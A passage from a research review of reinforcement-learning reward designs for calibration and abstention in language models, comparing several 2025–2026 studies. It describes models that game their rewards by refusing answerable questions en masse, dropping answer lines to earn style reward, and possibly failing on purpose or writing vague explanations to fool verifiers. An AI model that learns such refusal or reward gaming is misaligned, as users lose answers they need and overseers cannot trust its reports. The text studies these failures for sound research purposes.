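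Giving up raised the average reward under correctness plus twice Brier, which equals accuracy minus twice the Brier score. The model trained on that reward averaged 0.049 per question, while the model trained on correctness plus Brier, which kept trying, would have averaged 0.009 under the same rule. On easy questions the two models scored about the same (0.180 and 0.185), so the whole gain came from medium and hard questions. The model that gave up did not exploit the reward fully, since it still averaged −0.03 on hard questions and could have raised that to about 0 by refusing them all.

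Tan and colleagues print the model's responses to three questions they chose as illustrations from the last training step. The model answered one question with the name of a television production company in all eight attempts, at a confidence of 60 or 70 out of 100. It refused another all eight times, with replies such as "Unknown" and "Not provided" at confidence 0. On the third question it refused six times and answered "Hog" twice, at confidences of 60 and 70. None of the responses has a confidence between 0 and 60, as one would expect from a reward that, on average, penalizes answers with less than a 50% chance of being correct.

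The split question also shows how training reinforces refusal. "Hog" was wrong, so the two attempts received rewards of about −0.72 and −0.97, while the refusals received almost exactly 0. The group's average reward was −0.21, which gave each refusal an advantage of +0.21 and the two attempts advantages of −0.51 and −0.76. The next update therefore made refusal more likely.

Qwen 3 showed the same selective pattern in a direct count of its abstentions. After training on correctness plus the log score, it abstained on 7% of easy questions, 45% of medium ones and 66% of hard ones, compared with 0.2%, 2% and 6% after training on correctness alone. It was right on only about 31% of the hard questions it did attempt, far below the 65% above which answering earns more reward on average than abstaining. The theory predicts which questions a model abstains on more accurately than it predicts how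 many.

### Where exploitable rewards did little harm

On other datasets, the same two rewards left accuracy almost intact. The table gives overall accuracy for all seven pairs of model and dataset.

| Model and dataset | Before reinforcement learning | Correctness plus Brier | Correctness plus twice Brier | Correctness plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, BigMath | 25% | 67% | 67% | 63% |
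| Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA | 44% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen 3, DeepMath | 33% | 70% | 69% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5, DeepMath | 16% | 41% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5, HotpotQA-Modified | 28% | 42% | 29% | 10% |
| Qwen 3, HotpotQA-Modified | 31% | 42% | 37% | 33% |
| Gemma, HotpotQA-Modified | 30% | 42% | 30% | 42% |

Tan and colleagues leave the question of when exploitation occurs to future work, but their data allow some explanations to be tested.

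Low starting accuracy alone does not explain the collapses, although the worst one came from the lowest start. Qwen 2.5 began at 16% on DeepMath, and the formula rewards small losses of accuracy below about 25%. But all seven pairs started below both break-even accuracies, so in every case refusing would at first have earned more reward than an honest attempt at an average question. On the hardest third of BigMath, Qwen 2.5 started at only 8% but rose to 32% under twice Brier, about the same as under correctness-only training, even though refusing those problems would have earned it about 0.10 more reward per question.

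Accuracy after training separates the cases better. In the first three rows, a safe reward brought the model to 65% or more, at or above both break-even accuracies. In the other four, it brought the model to about 42%, below both. A model that quickly becomes good at a task seems to leave the range where refusing earns more reward than answering before it learns to refuse. Qwen 2.5 had room to improve quickly on BigMath. Before any extra training, it solved 56% of those problems when prompted in the format later used for reinforcement learning, compared with 32% of the DeepMath problems. A short round of imitation training to teach the format then lowered its accuracy to 25% on BigMath and 16% on DeepMath.

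The easy questions in HotpotQA-Modified are nearly the same as ordinary HotpotQA questions, and Qwen 2.5 started at 44% accuracy on both. After 500 steps of training on correctness plus the log score, it got 65% of the ordinary questions right but only 20% of the easy modified ones. The main difference is that the modified training set also contained questions with missing evidence. Training on those questions apparently led the model to refuse questions it could answer, much as training on hard questions led models to refuse easy ones in Che and colleagues' experiments. At an accuracy of 63%, trying and refusing earn almost the same under this reward, so it does little to discourage refusal. Under twice Brier, trying such a question and reporting confidence honestly earns about 0.16 more than refusing, and the model kept most of its correct answers.

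Another possible explanation is that a model can't learn to refuse if it never happens to refuse during training. Before training, Qwen 3 abstained on 13% of the HotpotQA-Modified questions but only 3% of the DeepMath ones, which fits the results for correctness plus the log score. But when the log score was the whole reward, the same model's abstention rate on DeepMath rose from 3% to 99.9%. A low initial refusal rate may slow the exploit, but it didn't prevent it when refusing increased the reward on nearly every question.

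Training length explains even less about which models stopped answering. Qwen 3 learned to refuse nearly all DeepMath questions within 150 steps, and Gemma took at most 60 steps on HotpotQA-Modified. Qwen 2.5 was still answering after 500 steps on ordinary HotpotQA. The exceptions might have stopped answering with longer training, but no run tested this.

Gemma's result under correctness plus the log score is the hardest to reconcile with the theory. That reward should be easier to exploit than correctness plus twice Brier, but Gemma abstained on 4% of questions under the log score and 43% under twice Brier. This may be chance. Under the eight safe rewards, Gemma's abstention rate ranged from 0.2% to 21% in no clear order, and two neighbouring rewards on the spectrum, correctness plus Brier and Overconfidence-1, gave 2% and 21%. With so much variation and only one run per reward, a single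 exception is weak evidence against the theory.

### Another look at the earlier result

Tan and colleagues note that Damani and colleagues found no concrete evidence of exploitation when they trained for correctness and calibration together. This may be partly due to the choice of test questions. Damani and colleagues' main HotpotQA test, unlike their training mixture, included every useful paragraph for each question, and selective refusal is hardest to see on such questions.

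In the later experiments, Qwen 3's accuracy on easy questions was 62.8% after training on correctness plus the log score, against 66.6% after correctness-only training, but its accuracy on hard questions halved. A test on easy questions alone would have missed that larger decline. In the earlier experiment, the loss on easy questions was similar, at 3.5 points. This doesn't show that the earlier model was refusing hard questions, but it can't rule it out.

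### How the safe rewards fared

None of the safe rewards caused a collapse. On three of Qwen 2.5's four datasets, accuracy under every safe reward stayed within two points of its level under correctness-only training. The log score did equally well at reduced weight, with 43.3% accuracy on DeepMath, where it had ended at zero at full weight.

The clear exception was the Brier-log hybrid on DeepMath. It brought Qwen 2.5 to only 26.4%, compared with 42.4% for correctness-only training and 40.6% for correctness plus Brier. The model had improved from 16%, so it was still learning, but slowly. Tan and colleagues suggest that heavy penalties for confident errors push an overconfident model towards its low-confidence responses. Those are less often correct, which leaves fewer correct answers to learn from. The hybrid also pays about half as much as correctness plus Brier for an honest attempt at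 a very hard question. Qwen 3 had no such trouble, reaching 74% on the same dataset with the hybrid. (Its DeepMath results under correctness-only and two other safe rewards are unreliable, because more than half of the responses broke the required format at test time.)

A safe reward also removes fewer of a model's existing refusals than correctness-only training does. Qwen 3 abstained on 27% of the hard HotpotQA-Modified questions before training. Correctness-only training cut this to 6%, but correctness plus Brier left it at 25% and the hybrid at 26%. Accuracy on those questions was 21.3% with correctness-only training, 18.9% with correctness plus Brier and 18.1% with the hybrid. The last two probably left more refusals because they give very little reward for attempting a question that the model is likely to get wrong.

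Overconfidence mostly followed the predicted order. On BigMath, Qwen 2.5's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 32 points under the correctness-only reward, 18 under Overconfidence-1000, 2 under correctness plus Brier and less than 1 under the hybrid. But large errors in opposite directions partly cancel in these averages. The model trained on correctness plus Brier was underconfident by 9 points on easy problems and overconfident by 19 on hard ones.

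### Failures that look like exploitation

Low confidence and falling accuracy can have other causes. In some early runs on HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen 2.5's average confidence settled near 0.1 for hundreds of steps while its accuracy rose. In one response it named the correct company, explained that the answer came directly from a source, and then stated a confidence of 10. Tan and colleagues think it had mistaken the 0-to-100 scale for a 0-to-10 scale. This happened under three safe rewards, and they replaced those runs.

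They also trained two Llama models on BigMath, but accuracy collapsed under both safe and exploitable rewards. They attribute the collapse to the training algorithm and leave both models out of their main results. The evidence for exploitation is stronger on HotpotQA-Modified, where accuracy falls mainly under exploitable rewards and most on hard questions, and where the models refuse at confidence 0 instead of answering. When Qwen 2.5 collapsed on DeepMath, its stated confidence also fell to the minimum, which points to exploitation there too.

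### Should "not enough information" count as correct?

When both useful paragraphs are missing, a model that writes "Not enough information" describes the material accurately, but the answer key marks it wrong. Whether this counts as exploitation therefore depends partly on what the developer wants. Some benchmarks, such as SQuAD 2.0, expect a model to abstain when the text does not contain the answer.

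Tan and colleagues leave open whether "not enough information" should count as correct, but their results show that accepting it on the hard questions would mean losing some correct answers. Qwen 2.5 answered 21% of those questions correctly under correctness-only training, presumably from memory or lucky guesses. If a refusal counted as correct, it would earn a full point at full confidence under correctness plus Brier, while an honest attempt with a 21% chance of being right would earn 0.04 on average.

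A developer can design the reward so that a model refuses below a chosen level of confidence. Tan and colleagues show how to do this by choosing a confidence t and subtracting constants from a safe reward, f(t) for a correct answer and g(t) for a wrong one. They describe t as the confidence below which abstaining is better, but the break-even accuracy is higher than t if the grader treats an abstention as a wrong answer at confidence 0. In that case, if the starting reward is correctness plus Brier, an honest attempt with probability p of success has an expected reward of (p − t)² and a refusal receives t², so answering has the higher expected reward only when p is above 2t. A developer who wants a model to refuse below 50% would therefore set t to 0.25.

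## Training runs that price abstention, and what keeps it in proportion

A developer who gives "I don't know" its own reward has to choose the amount. TruthRL uses the simplest scheme, with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

Pan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way as a baseline for their own method, TIAR. They used 656 factual questions with known answers, many of which the model didn't know. After 20 training steps, they tested the model on AbstentionBench, a collection of datasets that mix answerable questions with ones where the model should abstain. On FreshQA, which covers facts that change over time, the model abstained on 75.7% of the questions where it should have, and 73.6% of its abstentions were justified. It answered 54% of the answerable questions correctly.

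A model that Pan and colleagues trained by imitation to say "I don't know" did worse on the same dataset. It made 66.1% of the necessary abstentions and had an accuracy of 40%. But when they repeated the comparison with Qwen3-8B, the two methods performed almost equally. They did not include a model trained with a correctness-only reward, so we can't tell from their results how much of the abstention came from TruthRL's reward.

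### Setting the penalty from the model's own accuracy

TruthRL's break-even accuracy is one half for every model and every set of questions. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) instead measured a model's accuracy first, then chose penalties above and below the model's break-even point. They contrast this with earlier projects, including TruthRL, Reinforced Hesitation and *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, in which any threshold applies to the model's confidence, which nobody can observe directly.

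The training runs used the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The prompt asked for a number, or for "I don't know" if the model was not sure. A correct number earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong or unreadable answer lost λ points. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so the break-even penalty was 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34.

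Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model for 100 steps with penalties of 0.25, 0.8, 1.25 and 4 times that value. They ran the smallest and largest penalties twice and the others once. Before training, the model abstained on 2% of 500 test problems.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Break-even accuracy | Average reward for an attempt at the start | Abstentions after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 0.53 | 1% and 3% |
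| 1.87 | 65% | 0.14 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 75% | −0.17 | 6% |
| 9.36 | 90% | −2.10 | at least 99% in both runs |

The break-even rule predicts the results in the first two rows and the last, but not the third. In that run, the model kept answering even though an average attempt lost points at the start of training.

The model got better at mathematics during training. With a penalty of 2.93, its accuracy on the problems it answered passed 75% within 40 steps, and from then on answering earned more on average than abstaining. With a penalty of 9.36, its accuracy also rose, to 80% in one run and 77% in the other, but answering would have earned more than abstaining only above 90%. The model stopped answering between steps 40 and 80. By the end it abstained even on problems it had solved eight times out of eight before training.

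Accuracy on answered problems can rise without learning if the model skips the hard ones. Bottman and Oblomkov checked for this in two runs with the smallest penalty, where the model hardly ever abstained. Accuracy still rose, from 71% to 79% by step 40 in one run and from 73% to 79% by step 60 in the other, so most of the improvement did not come from skipping hard problems.

The rule is better at predicting whether a model keeps answering than which problems it declines. With the penalty of 2.93, the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved at most five times out of eight, and on 1% of the rest. It was more likely to decline hard problems, but it still attempted most of those whose earlier success rate was below the threshold. Under the largest penalty, refusal was nearly total and much less selective. Both results fit Che and colleagues' argument that a model's tendency to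 answer is largely shared across questions.

In Che and colleagues' theory, a model whose average accuracy is below the break-even point is heading for collapse, but they treat the model's ability as fixed. A model that is still learning can move above the break-even point before it stops answering, as in the exception in the third row.

### A race between learning to solve and learning to decline

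When attempts lose points on average, training makes them rarer. The remaining attempts still teach the model to solve problems, because correct ones score higher than wrong ones. If accuracy passes the break-even point while attempts are still common, answering starts to gain points on average and the model recovers. If the model stops attempting problems before then, it has no attempts left to learn from.

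Bottman and Oblomkov tested this explanation with a control called a lottery, which rewards each attempt at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training. At the start, the average reward is the same as it would be if a program checked each attempt. But a better attempt is no more likely to be rewarded than a worse one, so the reward gives no signal for improvement.

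They ran the control on logic puzzles and not on GSM8K. Each puzzle gives a set of facts and rules and asks whether a certain conclusion follows from them. When it does not follow, the model has two options:

- It can falsely claim that the conclusion follows, which earns a fixed reward.
- It can say that the conclusion does not follow and list everything that does. This earns a larger or smaller reward, depending on the run, but only if a program accepts the list.

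The false claim takes the place of "I don't know" here because it always earns a reward. Adding λ to every reward in the GSM8K experiment gives abstention a guaranteed reward of λ and a correct answer a reward of 1 + λ. A single ratio describes both tasks: the average reward for an attempt at the start of training, divided by the guaranteed reward.

The table shows how often a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still gave the honest answer on these puzzles at the end of training. At the start, it did so 99% of the time.

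| Ratio at the start | Honest answers when a program checked them | Honest answers under the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76%, 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 85%, 68%, 78%, 83% | 0%, 1%, 0%, 0% |
| 1.07 | 94%, 96% | 87% |

At a ratio of 0.95, all four models recovered when a program checked their work, although one fell to 6% first. All four models in the lottery collapsed. The two groups faced the same average rewards at the start, so this is strong evidence that improvement on the task causes the recovery.

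The GSM8K runs fall in similar places on this scale. The model survived a penalty of 2.93, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.94, but not a penalty of 9.36, which corresponds to 0.78. However, only one run was done at 0.94, and a repeat might end differently, since two runs of the logic task at 0.93 looked alike for the first 30 steps and then ended far apart.

Bottman and Oblomkov built a mathematical model of the race to predict how likely a run is to recover. On a harder version of the puzzles, they recorded the model's prediction before running the experiment. It gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of recovery, and none of the three recovered. This agrees with the prediction but is only a weak test of it, because a forecast of certain failure would also have been right. The more informative prediction was that the checked runs would stay above the lottery runs, and they did. The checked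 runs ended at 20% to 47% honest answers, while every lottery run ended near zero.

The race may also explain an observation from Reinforced Hesitation, a 2025 project that trained models with penalties for wrong answers. According to Bottman and Oblomkov, the models abstained too much for a while under one penalty and on everything under a harsher one. The project attributed the temporary phase to the models learning where to abstain. Learning to solve the problems would produce the same pattern, so a control such as the lottery is needed to distinguish the two explanations.

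Because of this race, it may help to start with a generous reward for attempts and tighten it after the model has improved. On the harder puzzles, Bottman and Oblomkov first trained the model with a scheme that gave a reward only for answers with a valid proof or list, and its success rate rose from 66% to 77%. Three runs then trained this improved model with the reward under which the original model had fallen to between 20% and 47%, and they ended at 78% to 82%.

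The equivalent for abstention would be to start with a low penalty and raise it later. On GSM8K, when the model's accuracy is 70%, an average attempt loses points if the penalty is above about 2.3. After accuracy rises to 79%, that threshold is about 3.8. Nobody tested that schedule on abstention in these experiments, and all three runs on the puzzles started from the same improved model.

### Legal answers that never commit

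A model can also stop answering when its reward has no term for abstention. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on 476 yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. They instructed the model to analyse the scenario and finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

The reward measured only how much a response looked like legal writing. It counted citations, legal terms and words, compared each count with the starting model's average, and added the results with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3. The reward did not depend on whether the response gave the right answer, or any answer at all.

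| 320 test questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with an answer line | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Nearly all of the lost accuracy comes from missing answers. Only about 35 responses still contained an answer, too few to tell whether the model's legal ability changed. On a separate set of 84 held-out questions, the model answered five after training and got one right.

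Sahoo and Shenk offer a proof that a model does best under such a reward by never committing to an answer. They assume that the model can write equally long and citation-filled text with or without an answer line. Leaving the line out then doesn't lower the reward, and a model that sometimes replies with only "Answer: Yes" gets a lower reward than one that always writes an essay.

The proof supports only a weaker conclusion, that the model loses no reward by leaving out the answer line. Under the same assumption, an essay earns exactly the same reward with or without a final answer, so the reward gives the model no reason to prefer leaving it out.

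A technical limit probably caused the rest of the drop in answers. The experiment cut off every response at 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, more than 256 tokens can hold. The average response grew from 136 tokens at the start of training to about 250 in the second half. The answer had to come last, so a response that reached the limit was cut off before giving it. Sahoo and Shenk say that they cannot separate this effect from a learned preference for not committing, and that testing the trained model with a higher limit would help settle the question. The result is therefore good evidence that a poorly designed reward can remove answers, but it only weakly supports the claim that the model learned to avoid giving them.

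They also designed a warning signal, the Confidence Theater Score, which was not part of the reward. It combines citations, legal terms and length into a number between 0 and 1, where a high value means the response looks lawyerly. After training, nearly every response to the 84 held-out questions scored about 0.99 and nearly all failed to give the right answer, so the score could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones.

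The first check failed because it measured the same features as the reward. In practice it measured little except length, since an extra citation barely changed the result. A second check, on whether citations looked plausible, did no better. All 12 case names the program extracted from the held-out responses passed, including one that appeared five times. But a name could pass with only three letters for each party. The share of responses with an answer line, which the reward did not cover, showed the problem immediately.

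To fix this, Sahoo and Shenk suggest adding a correctness term worth +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, the same values TruthRL uses. They calculate that the term needs a weight above 2 to make a bare correct answer competitive, because a bare answer scores about 2 points less on style than a long essay that gives no answer.

That calculation assumes that the model knows which answer is correct. At the model's starting accuracy of 55.6%, a guess earns only 0.11 times the weight on average, so the weight would have to be about 19. They also recommend two simpler changes: asking for the answer first, and stopping the reward for length before a response reaches the limit. They did not test any of these changes.

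### An abstention reward that follows the model's success rate

A fixed reward for abstaining does not account for a question's difficulty. TIAR starts from TruthRL's reward and adds 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention, where p is the model's success rate on that question. In the earlier group of one correct answer, four wrong answers and three abstentions, this raises each abstention's advantage from 0.54 to 1.14. If four answers are correct and one is wrong, with the same three abstentions, each abstention's advantage falls from −0.54 to −1.14.

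TIAR's adjustment leaves TruthRL's fixed threshold of one half unchanged, although Pan and colleagues present it as a correction to that threshold. The adjustment is positive below one half and negative above it, so TIAR pushes harder in the same direction as TruthRL.

An abstention reward that rises when attempts fail might lead a model to fail on purpose. For example, the reward for abstaining could be 1 − 2p, where p is the measured success rate. On a question that the model can answer correctly 80% of the time, eight honest attempts would earn 0.6 each on average. If the model instead gave one deliberately wrong answer and abstained seven times, the measured success rate would be 0, each abstention would earn 1, and the eight responses would average 0.75.

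GRPO would be unlikely to teach a model this trick, because it trains each response on that response's own advantage. The deliberately wrong answer has the lowest reward in its group, so training makes it less likely, and it gets no credit for its effect on the other seven responses. TIAR also leaves the rewards themselves unchanged. A training method that rewarded the group as a whole could teach the model the trick. Pan and colleagues did not look for deliberate failures, but TIAR's accuracy stayed close to TruthRL's, which rules out failures on a large scale.

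TIAR makes no adjustment when every response in a group is an abstention, because there are no attempts from which to estimate a success rate. It therefore cannot correct a model that has stopped answering altogether.

The evidence that TIAR improves on TruthRL is thin. Pan and colleagues combined the share of necessary abstentions that a model made and the share of its abstentions that were justified into one score, called F1. TIAR had the higher F1 on 17 of 31 datasets, barely more than half, and each result comes from a single training run. Their comparison of different strengths for the adjustment suggests that chance plays a large part:

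| Strength of the adjustment | FreshQA accuracy | FreshQA F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (TruthRL) | 54% | 74.7 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 71.5 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 74.9 |
| 1.0 (TIAR) | 55% | 74.5 |

There is no obvious reason why a weak adjustment should lower accuracy by 17 points when a stronger one doesn't lower it at all. Pan and colleagues conclude that a small adjustment makes training unstable, but a single bad run would produce the same result. They also give two different averages for TruthRL's accuracy across the benchmark, 67.1% and 72.7%, a gap larger than almost any difference between the two methods.

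### Measuring ability before training

A developer can also estimate each question's difficulty in advance. *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents AWA-RL, a method that does this for search agents, which are models that look up information over several steps before answering. The questions require the agent to combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and the agent can reply "not enough information" if its searches fail.

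The first training runs used fixed rewards for refusing, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 99.9% of the test questions after training with a refusal reward of only 0.05. With no reward for refusing, the same model learned to answer 49.3% of the questions correctly.

By the break-even rule, a reward of 0.05 for refusing should discourage only attempts with less than a 5% chance of success. The reward did more damage than that, possibly because GRPO's normalization can cancel the size of a refusal reward, as it can the size of a penalty. In a group with one refusal and 15 wrong answers, the refusal gets the same large advantage whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.9. A model that has not yet learned to search produces many such groups.

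The race is a further reason, and another experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports it. They first taught the model to search by having it imitate 5,000 examples from a larger model. When they then trained it with a refusal reward of 0.2, it refused 23.9% of questions and did not collapse. At 0.8, it refused only 44.1%.

AWA-RL sets the refusal reward for each question in three steps.

1. *Measure.* A version of the model that never abstains attempts every training question several times. The share of correct answers is its success rate, p, which the program raises to at least 0.05.
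2. *Encourage.* The program raises p to a power between 0 and 1, called the courage factor, and sets the refusal reward at 1 minus the result. With a courage factor of 0.2, a question with a success rate of 0.3 gets 1 − 0.3^0.2, or about 0.21. An attempt is worth 0.3 on average, so answering still pays. With a factor of 1, refusing would earn 0.7 and the model should give up.
3. *Correct.* During training, the program compares the actual share of refusals with the share that the first two steps imply. If the model refuses too often, refusing earns less, down to −1 when it refuses everything. If it refuses too rarely, refusing earns more.

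Suppose that the expected share of refusals is 20% and the model refuses 60% of the time. That is halfway from the expected share to total refusal, so the reward moves halfway from 0.21 to −1 and becomes about −0.39. Refusing now earns less than a wrong answer. (Zhang and colleagues smooth the correction over several steps, so that one unusual batch does not change it much.)

Unlike a fixed reward, this correction lowers the reward for refusing as refusals become more common, which works against a collapse into refusal. The table shows averages over three sets of test questions.

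| Starting model | Reward for refusing | Correct | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search training | 0 | 49.3% | 49.0% | 1.7% |
| No search training | 0.05 | 0% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| No search training | AWA-RL, courage 0.2 | 45.9% | 29.5% | 24.6% |
| Taught to search | 0 | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Taught to search | 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Taught to search | AWA-RL, courage 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |

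The last two rows are the fairest comparison because AWA-RL and the fixed reward produce almost the same share of wrong answers. AWA-RL gives about four more correct answers per hundred questions. Its advantage is much larger for the model without search training, since every positive fixed reward that Zhang and colleagues tried made that model refuse nearly every question.

A model cannot raise AWA-RL's basic refusal reward by failing on purpose during training, because the measurement that sets the reward is finished before training starts. The measured model had no reason to fail either, since its own training rewarded only correct answers. This protection would weaken if a developer repeated the measurement after each round of training. A model could then raise its refusal reward for the next round by doing badly in the current one, although GRPO gives a response no credit for rewards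 in later rounds.

The fixed measurement causes a different problem because it goes out of date. The expected share of refusals reflects what the model could do before this stage of training. If the model then learns to answer everything and stops refusing, the correction raises the reward for a refusal to 1, the same as for a correct answer. This pushes an improved model to keep refusing questions it can now answer. The courage factor limits this by keeping the expected share low, but a developer still has to choose the factor's value by trial. Zhang and colleagues tested several values on one 7-billion-parameter model and judged each run by its totals of correct, wrong and refused answers, which don't separate deliberately wrong answers from honest mistakes.

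### Rewarding the model for saying what is missing

TIAR and AWA-RL both reward a model for recognising the limits of its ability. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) instead addresses questions that no one could answer as written. In one example, the model must find the value of x² + y, but the problem defines only x. A useful reply is that the answer cannot be determined because y is missing.

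They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in two stages. The model first imitated about 4,600 worked examples, some of which ended in an abstention with an explanation. Reinforcement learning followed, on mathematics questions of which about 70% were answerable and 30% were not. The reward depends on which kind of question the model faces:

| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
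| Correct answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong or invented answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without it | −1 | 0.3 |

(A correctly formatted response earns another point on both kinds of question.)

Refusing everything is a bad strategy under these rules. A model that always abstained would lose a point on each of the 70% of questions that are answerable, so it would average −0.4 even if all its explanations for the unanswerable ones were right. A model that answered everything would average at least 0. To gain by abstaining, the model needs good evidence that something is missing. If it solves half of the answerable questions and its explanations are right half of the time, it should abstain only when it is at least 70% sure that a question is unanswerable.

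Mixing the two kinds of question matters because training on one kind can change how a model treats the other. In an extreme case, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a code model to find bugs using only buggy programs. Within 30 steps it called every correct program buggy, although it had recognised 80% of them as correct before training.

Mixing unanswerable questions into training is not enough on its own to keep refusals in proportion. Zhang and colleagues did this with their search agents, without any special penalty for refusing an answerable question. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, the model without prior search training refused 52.2% of the test questions, and its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 30.5%, while the model that had already learned to search refused only 1.8%. Abstain-R1 explicitly penalizes refusing answerable questions and starts with a stage of imitation,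 which may make its results less dependent on the starting model.

Liang and colleagues report that their model abstains and explains much better than the model they started from, and still performs well on answerable questions. They consider it competitive with DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, on unanswerable questions.

A model gains nothing by failing on purpose under this reward, because the labels that separate answerable from unanswerable questions are fixed before training and a wrong answer can't make abstaining more valuable. The weak point is the explanation, which earns 0.7 of the 1 point for a good abstention. A small verifier model checks whether it matches a reference explanation, and a model in training might learn to write vague or all-inclusive explanations that the verifier accepts. Liang and colleagues chose a strict verifier to reduce this risk. They also used a different,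 stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to judge explanations in their tests, so explanations that only the first verifier would accept would not have improved the reported results.

On an answerable problem that the model cannot solve, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" loses a point. Abstain-R1 thus learns to recognize when a question lacks information, but on every other question its reward discourages admitting ignorance even more than a correctness-only reward does.

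## Training runs that reward a model for judging its own work

A verdict such as "correct" or "incorrect" is less detailed than a confidence number, but a model can give reasons for it, and a grader can check them. DeepSeekMath-V2, DeepSeek's proof-writing model, gets part of its reward for judging its own proofs in this way.

### A reward for a proof and its review

To train the verifier that grades the proofs, Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to grade a sample of them. They added a meta-verifier to stop the verifier from inventing faults. It judges whether the faults named in the verifier's reviews exist and justify the grade, and it was trained on mathematicians' scores for those reviews.

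Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's judgement of its reviews raised their average quality score from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's grades stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier also produced those quality scores, so part of the improvement could come from reviews that score higher without being better.

The proof generator then writes a proof followed by its own review. Let s be the verifier's grade for the proof, s′ the generator's grade for it, and m the meta-verifier's score for the review. A response in the required format earns

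0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m.

The table applies these weights to several responses, on the assumption that the meta-verifier gives full marks to an accurate review and none to one that reports an invented fault.

| Proof | The model's review | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Grade 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gaps | Grade 0.5, names the gaps | 0.62 |
| Fatally flawed | Grade 0, names the flaw | 0.24 |
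| Fatally flawed | Grade 0, invents a flaw | 0 |
| Fatally flawed | Grade 1 | 0 |
| Empty | Grade 0, points out that there is no proof | 0.24 |

An honest review of a flawed proof earns 0.24 more reward than a false claim of success. But an empty proof with an honest review earns just as much as a serious attempt that fails, and the flaw in an empty proof is much easier to find.

Suppose an attempt has probability p of producing a complete proof and otherwise contains a fatal flaw. A model that recognizes and explains every flaw has an expected reward of 0.24 + 0.76p, so trying always earns more than giving up. A model that never notices its flaws and calls every proof complete has an expected reward of only p, so giving up earns more on any problem it has less than a 24% chance of solving. For a model that catches half of its flaws, the break-even point falls to about 14%.

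The meta-verifier creates this opportunity. Without it, a model could grade every doubtful proof 0 and expect a reward of 0.24 + 0.52p, which is never less than the reward for an empty proof. The meta-verifier stops the model from inventing faults, but it also means that a failed attempt may earn nothing.

Two features of the training make giving up less likely. Shao and colleagues start the generator from the trained verifier, so it has practised finding faults before it earns rewards for proofs. They also instruct the model to present the best solution it can, and warn it that falsely claiming to be correct is the worst possible response. These instructions may account for some of the honesty in the reviews, but Shao and colleagues did not compare training with and without them.

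### What DeepSeekMath-V2 achieved

The model's grades help separate good proofs from bad ones. On 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Shao and colleagues ran 32 independent attempts per problem and let the model revise each proof up to seven times. The proofs the model graded highest scored well above the average of all the attempts. However, the scores came from a verifier that the model had been rewarded in training for agreeing with, so mathematicians' grades would be stronger evidence.

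Mathematicians graded DeepSeekMath-V2's competition results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. When it did not fully solve a problem, it usually identified the real faults in its review of its own work.

These results required a large search. For each problem, the system began with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparison model without the reward for self-review, so we can't tell from the scores how much that reward contributed, though the scores make it implausible that the model gave up on many problems.

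As the generator improves, its errors become harder to spot, and the verifier needs new training examples to detect them. In the last two rounds of training, Shao and colleagues produced these examples without human graders. They generated many reviews of each proof, checked the faults with further reviews, and used the lowest grade that enough checks confirmed. If no review found a genuine fault, the proof received a 1. In spot checks, the labels agreed well with experts' judgments, although the procedure would still pass an error that every review missed.

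### One model that solves and checks

A program can grade short mathematical answers against an answer key, so they don't need a trained verifier. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, But Verify*, used such grades to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters to check their own solutions. In their method, RISE, the model is given some of its latest solutions with the original problems, writes a critique of each, and predicts the program's grade. The reward for that prediction trains only the critique and the predicted grade, so the model can't earn more by writing obviously wrong solutions.

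Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *FABSVer*, instead had the same models write the solution and the verdict in one response, with a joint reward:

| Answer | Accurate verdict | Inaccurate verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | 0.25 | 0 |

A model that gives up and writes "Incorrect" gets a reward of 0.25. If it makes a real attempt with probability p of success and still writes "Incorrect", its average reward is 0.25 + 0.25p, so giving up never earns more on average than trying.

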